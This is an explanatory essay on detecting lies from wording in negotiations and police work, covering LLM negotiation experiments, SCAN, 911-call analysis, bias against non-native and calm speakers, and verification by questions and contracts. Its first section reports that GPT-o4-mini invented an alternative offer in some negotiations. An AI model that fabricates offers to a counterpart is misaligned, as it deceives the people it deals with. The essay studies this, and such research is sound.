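Faking a cue gains a negotiator little if wording has little effect on the outcome. One way to measure that effect is to run the same negotiation with and without messages, as Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did in *LLM Rationalis?* with four small OpenAI models. They compared the models with people from an earlier experiment. The buyer of a house would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. The two sides negotiated in ordinary language in one version and could only exchange prices in the other.

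Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations in total, some without verbal messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also removed the messages from some of their simulations. The table gives selected results.

| Study and negotiators | Measure | With messages | Offers only |
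|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, people | Median price | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| Same study, GPT-4.1-nano | Median price | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| Same study, GPT-o4-mini | Median price | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| Liang and Xu, GPT-5-mini | Buyer's share of the gains | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.2, uninformed buyer | Buyer's share of the gains | 68% | 60% |
| Same study, GPT-5.2, uninformed seller | Seller's share of the gains | 57% | 56% |

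In the house sale, the messages made almost no difference to the median price, but they gave negotiators an opportunity to mislead. GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations and people did so in 3%, though with 100 negotiations per model this difference could easily be due to chance.

In Liang and Xu's contracts, messages mattered more but didn't consistently help one side. Removing them moved gains towards buyers for OpenAI's smaller models and towards sellers for Google's mid-range and strongest ones. The cost of delay stated in the prompts had a much larger influence on how the two sides divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that the researchers could explain. These comparisons don't show which words mattered, because the researchers removed all the messages at once.

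Vaccaro and co-workers held a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents that then took part in 182,812 negotiations. According to Shah and colleagues, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and were better at finding deals that benefited both sides. A language model can easily sound warm whether or not its claims are true, so its warmth is little evidence that they are. Warmth may still help both sides, since both can end up worse off without a deal.

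Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained sellers also seem to have relied on friendly messages to close deals. With messages, one version of the trained seller made a deal in 76% of negotiations with a buyer who did not know the seller's limit. Without them, it made a deal in only 30%, although the average price in those deals was almost the same. The seller was trained with messages, so some of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format. With or without messages, the buyers who agreed paid, on average, slightly more than the goods were worth to them.

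## What happens when people act on these cues

A weak, easily faked cue can still be worth acting on if doing so causes little trouble. Suppose a buyer notices that a seller wrote "It cost 900" instead of "I paid 900" and asks to see the receipt. An honest seller loses a minute looking for it, and the buyer gets better evidence than the wording.

Cheap screening could also help someone with more messages than they can check. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 messages a company receives from suppliers are lies, and its staff have time to check 100. They would find about 30 lies by checking messages at random, about 37 by checking messages flagged by a detector that is right 58% of the time, and about 47 if the detector were right 67% of the time. A word-count program costs almost nothing to run, so it may be worth using even to find seven more lies.

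Martlew, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure*, propose this kind of screening for employers. They analysed 54 interviews that followed a workplace simulation in which nine of the interviewees had secretly worked against the organisation. These insiders used more negative emotion words, more words about thinking and more words referring to themselves. Nine people are too few to establish these differences, and the distancing explanation predicts less self-reference, not more. Martlew and colleagues also cite an experiment in which readers' accuracy rose from chance to 68% once they knew which word categories mattered. That is encouraging, but the readers seem to have learned cues that researchers had already found in messages of the same kind.

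The case against screening is that it can harm honest suppliers and falsely reassure staff. Of the 100 messages that staff check with the 58% detector, about 63 are honest. If staff accuse the senders instead of checking, they insult about 63 honest suppliers. The detector leaves 532 messages unflagged, and 126 of them, or 24%, are lies. Staff who relaxed about these messages would be trusting a group with almost as high a share of lies as the full set.

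The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people check a flagged statement or act as if the check had already been done. Police forces have used word cues for long enough that their experience gives some idea of which is more likely.

### Scientific Content Analysis

Avinoam Sapir, a former Israeli polygraph examiner, developed Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) from his experience with the people he tested, and investigators in many countries now use it. The examinee writes down everything that happened in a given period, without interruption. A trained analyst marks up the statement and either judges whether it is true or uses the marks to prepare questions. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts*, note that the method has no fixed list of criteria or standard scoring, and that Sapir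 gave no theory of why the criteria should work.

Twelve criteria seem to drive most analyses. Pronouns and the first-person past tense ("I went") count as signs of truth. Corrections, admitted gaps in memory and extraneous information, which could include an explanation nobody asked for, count as signs of lying. Introducing people by name and role, as in "my friend John", is considered better than an unexplained "we". About 20% of the statement is expected to lead up to the event, 50% to describe it and 30% to cover what followed. Switching from "car" to "vehicle" for no apparent reason also arouses suspicion.

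Two early field studies seemed to favour SCAN. In one, it classified 84% of 30 suspects' statements correctly. In the other, trained users judged 78% of 27 statements correctly, but experienced officers who did not use SCAN did about as well. In both studies, nobody knew for certain which statements were true. SCAN may also have influenced the investigations used to check its results, because if an analyst wrongly judges a false statement truthful, the police may stop investigating and never discover the mistake. In a later experiment with four statements about traffic accidents, officers using SCAN were right 68% of the time, officers without it 72% and students 65%.

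Bogaard and colleagues asked 117 students at Maastricht University to write one true and one invented account of a recent bad experience. Raters who did not know which accounts were true then checked them for the criteria. The table shows how many accounts met each criterion except denial of allegations, which could not arise because nobody had accused the students of anything.

| Criterion | SCAN reads it as | True accounts | Invented accounts |
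|---|---|---|---|
| People introduced by name and role | Truth | 77% | 87% |
| Expected structure | Truth | 68% | 56% |
| Emotions | Truth | 84% | 76% |
| Objective and subjective time | Truth | 62% | 69% |
| First person singular, past tense | Truth | 92% | 94% |
| Pronouns | Truth | 97% | 97% |
| Change in wording | Lie | 12% | 25% |
| Corrections | Lie | 56% | 58% |
| Lack of conviction or memory | Lie | 19% | 16% |
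| Out-of-sequence or extraneous information | Lie | 21% | 22% |
| Missing information | Lie | 75% | 68% |

Only the change in wording differed reliably between true and invented accounts. If 30% of statements were lies, about 47% of those with a change in wording would be false, but relying on this cue would miss three-quarters of the lies. On accounts it had not been fitted to, a formula combining the criteria correctly classified 53% of the true accounts and 49.6% of the invented ones. The raters agreed closely on which criteria each account met, so careless reading doesn't explain the poor results.

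SCAN treats corrections and admitted memory gaps as signs of lying, but Criteria Based Content Analysis, a better supported method, treats them as signs of truth. In these accounts they were about equally common in truths and lies, which supports neither reading. The students describing a bad experience had less at stake than suspects do, and the experiment did not test whether SCAN helps interviewers think of good questions. That may be its safest use, since interviewers can check the answers.

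### Judging callers by how they ask for help

In the United States, some police officers listen to emergency calls for signs that the caller committed the crime. The method comes from Tracy Harpster, a police officer in Ohio, who collected 100 recordings for his master's thesis, half of them from callers later found guilty. He identified 20 indicators. Guilty callers supposedly gave extraneous information, were too polite and "possessed the problem", as in "I have an injured person." The "I" counted against the caller, although under the distancing explanation it would be reassuring.

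Harpster and Susan Adams, a former FBI instructor, later produced a checklist with 15 indicators of innocence and 38 of guilt. The news organisation ProPublica describes their report on a Colorado widow suspected of killing her husband. They counted the word "blood" as a sign of guilt, though "bleeding" would not have been, and thought "I'm sorry" and "thank you" were inappropriately polite. A jury convicted her, but the police also had significant other evidence.

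The original results were strong, with extraneous information alone predicting guilt 91% of the time. But Markey et al. (2022) point out that Harpster seems to have coded the calls alone, after contacting the detectives on each case, so he may have known who was guilty. When other researchers used coders who did not know, only two of 22 tests gave similar results. Those studies were small and could have missed moderate effects, but some cues also changed direction. A voice that rose and fell was supposed to indicate innocence, but in a larger FBI sample it was more common among guilty callers.

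O'Donnell, Shelton and colleagues (2022), in *My child is missing*, tested the checklist on 70 calls about missing children. In 27 of them, the caller had killed the child or knew that the child was dead. Six of the checklist's 43 items differed significantly between true and false reports, when chance alone would produce about two. Extraneous information appeared in 26 of the 27 false reports, but also in 37 of the 43 true ones. Vague terms such as "I think" and "maybe" appeared in 26 false reports and 32 true ones, so an officer who suspected everyone who used them would have suspected more truthful callers than deceptive ones.

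O'Donnell and colleagues also expected guilty callers to distance themselves by saying "the child" or "a child", but guilty callers did so about as often as truthful ones. Of nine guilty callers who were not the child's biological parents, seven said "my" or "our". They may have wanted to sound like close, worried relatives, as the strategic view suggests.

The best evidence for the general idea comes from Markey et al. Three judges, who did not know the outcomes, rated 86 features of each call, such as whether the caller was evasive, self-dramatising or coherent. The researchers built a profile of a deceptive caller from 82 calls and then compared 64 new calls with it. Deceptive callers matched the profile better by 1.32 standard deviations, or about 75% accuracy, which is far stronger than any pronoun cue. But the judges heard the callers' voices and needed about 25 minutes for each call.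 The researchers also relied mainly on court convictions to classify callers as deceptive. If juries tend to convict people whose calls sound wrong, some of the link between sound and guilt is circular. Markey et al. warn against using the cues to decide whether someone is guilty.

Ordinary listeners do much worse. In Markey, Feeney and colleagues' *The (Mis)utilization of Cues During Deception Detection in 911 Homicide Calls* (2022), 93 students judged calls from a set of 110. They were right 53% of the time but agreed with each other 76% of the time. A detective who asks a colleague for a second opinion could therefore easily get the same wrong answer.

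Police and prosecutors have still acted on the method. ProPublica documented more than 100 cases in 26 states in which the method played a pivotal role in arrests, prosecutions or convictions. In Missouri, a dispatch supervisor told a jury that Russ Faria's call reporting his wife's death sounded staged. The jury convicted him, and he spent three and a half years in prison before a second trial cleared him. In Illinois, a detective trained by Harpster testified about Jessica Logan's call at her trial, and the jury convicted her of murdering her baby son. The effect of his testimony is hard to judge because the state also cited a $25,000 life insurance policy and a web search about suffocation, Capitol News Illinois reports. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the judgment against her in 2024, in a ruling that dealt with a video of her re-enacting the death for the police, according to Justia's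 *People v. Logan*.

Courts rarely test the method directly. An Alabama judge stopped Harpster from testifying in 2009 because no other studies supported his work. But *911 Call Analysis* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2025) explains that prosecutors can present the same conclusions through ordinary witnesses, who do not have to meet the standards for experts. One prosecutor wrote to Harpster that she had done this by "getting creative". Adams defends the method, arguing that investigators should look at the indicators in combination and alongside the facts of the case. Some agencies told ProPublica that they regarded it only as a source of leads. A thesis by Gladstone (2020) also reported high reliability for the checklist, but from six calls. Sanford's *This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls* (2026), an article for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly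 convicted people, reports that police departments were still paying up to $3,500 for the training in June 2026.

### Who gets wrongly suspected

Some innocent people are more likely to be wrongly suspected than others. *Failing to Express Emotion on 911 Calls Triggers Suspicion Through Violating Expectations* (2025), by Salerno, Bean and colleagues, concerns callers who sound calmer than people expect. Sanford describes experiments by Salerno's team in which listeners heard the same script with different amounts of emotion. Civilians and police officers were more suspicious of the calmer callers, and officers needed to hear strong emotion before their suspicion fell. With real calls, listeners suspected unemotional callers whether the courts had convicted or exonerated them. Markey et al. found that deceptive callers sounded more emotional than truthful ones, so people who suspect calm callers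 may be suspecting the wrong ones. Shock, culture, personality and autism can all make an innocent person sound flat.

People using a second language face a similar problem. Tache, Warmelink and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*, interviewed 132 students in Britain who spoke English as a second language. Half had to lie about their plans for their next trip home. Lying had no detectable effect on their use of "I", "we", or words about thinking or social life. Some of these measures did vary with the students' cultural background, so a program using them would have sorted the students by culture rather than honesty.

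Human judges may also be biased against non-native speakers. Tache and colleagues cite research in which observers tended to call non-native speakers liars even when they were telling the truth, but did not do this with native speakers. Accents may explain much of this, and typed messages don't have them. But second-language writers can still break rules that analysts apply to native English. Harpster's checklist counts awkward phrases and short answers as signs of guilt, and a supplier with limited English will probably produce both. SCAN's rule about changes in wording could similarly penalise someone who writes "bill" in one sentence and "invoice" in the next because a dictionary lists both. Published tests do little to rule out this problem, since Markey et al. used only calls from English speakers.

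### Accusing on a machine's advice

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation is embarrassing and may damage a relationship. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), Alicia von Schenk and colleagues tested whether a lie-detection algorithm would change this. They used written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false, and trained a language model that classified about 67% of the statements correctly. They then asked about 2,000 people to judge statements with or without the model's help.

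Without the algorithm, participants accused the writer only 19% of the time, though they knew that half the statements were false. When they were automatically shown a verdict of "false" from the algorithm, about 40% made an accusation. When they could choose whether to see the verdict, only about a third asked for it, but around 85% of those who asked and got "false" accused the writer.

If the algorithm is equally accurate with truths and lies, it would wrongly flag 33 of every 100 honest writers. People who ask for its advice and follow it 85% of the time would then accuse about 28 of them. People who asked for the verdict were not generally more inclined to accuse, so the advice seems to have made accusing feel acceptable. Someone who accuses a supplier because "the software flagged it" may feel less responsible for being wrong, though the experiment did not measure this. The stakes were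 small and the participants had no continuing relationship with the writers they accused, so a negotiator who needs the other side's goodwill may hesitate more.

The law gives a wrongly accused negotiator little specific protection. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that police, migration or border authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. It allows them where other law does, but requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not specify whether a program that analyses only text counts as a similar tool, though one sold to the police as a lie detector might well count. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, but the ban generally does not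 cover text analysis because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. None of these rules covers a buyer who runs a seller's emails through a lie detector before agreeing on a price.

### What a negotiator can do instead

Asking a direct question is often more useful than analysing the other side's wording. In *Curtailing Deception* (1999), Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson had people negotiate while holding information that would weaken their position. Nobody volunteered it without being asked. When asked directly, 61% revealed it and 39% lied. Asking therefore leads some people to lie who would otherwise have stayed silent, but that can still help the person asking, since a false answer in writing is easier to challenge later than silence.

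The phrasing of a question matters too. In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) asked people to play the seller of a used iPod that had crashed. When the buyer asked, "What can you tell me about it?", 8% of sellers mentioned the problem. This rose to 61% for "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and 89% for "What problems does it have?" A buyer whose question assumes a problem seems to know something already and to be hard to put off. For the bicycle, "What needs fixing?" is probably a better question than "Is it in good condition?"

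Questions work less well when the other side can give a true but misleading answer. The students in the land experiment by Rogers and colleagues asked about the buyer's plans, and the buyer's palter still lowered their price. "Are you considering any commercial use?" would have been harder to answer with a palter. Questions also can't reveal a problem the seller doesn't know about, and, as in the hidden-sum game, they may not help a listener who can't check the answers.

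Asking for something checkable deals with that last weakness. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 sellers lie about having paid 900, that 80% of the honest ones can find a receipt, and that 5% of the liars forge one. Of the 575 sellers who produce a receipt, 560, or 97%, are honest. The phrase "I paid" raised that share only from 70% to 78%. Of the 425 sellers without a receipt, 140 are honest people who lost it, so a missing receipt is a better reason to ask another question than to accuse the seller. A receipt also doesn't show what has happened to the brakes since the purchase.

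Interviewers can ask for details of an event even when no document exists. Tache and colleagues describe earlier research in which pairs of people built a timeline of their movements together. Using only the timelines, researchers correctly classified 71% of the truthful pairs and 87% of the deceptive ones. But when Tache and colleagues asked recent migrants to Britain for sketches and timelines, they found no difference between liars and truth-tellers. Counting details may therefore fail for some of the same people as counting pronouns. Checking whether a detail is true does not depend on how the speaker talks.

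Where a buyer can't check a claim before paying, the contract can make a false one expensive. Suppose a seller can get 100 more by claiming that the gears are sound. The buyer agrees, on condition that the seller returns the 100 and pays another 150 if a mechanic finds otherwise within a week. If there is a 50% chance that the buyer will have the bicycle inspected and the fault will come to light, then

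expected gain from lying = 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

An honest seller with sound gears expects to lose nothing by accepting the condition, so the buyer learns something from a refusal. But an honest seller might also refuse because of the paperwork or because they aren't sure about the gears.

Such a term fails if the seller disappears, if nobody carries out the inspection, or if recovering the money costs more than the amount recovered. It also punishes honest mistakes as heavily as lies, so a cautious seller may charge more to accept it. And it can't cover a claim like "I can't go below 850", because an inspection can't reveal the lowest price a seller would accept. The buyer can test that claim only by offering less and being ready to buy the other bicycle.
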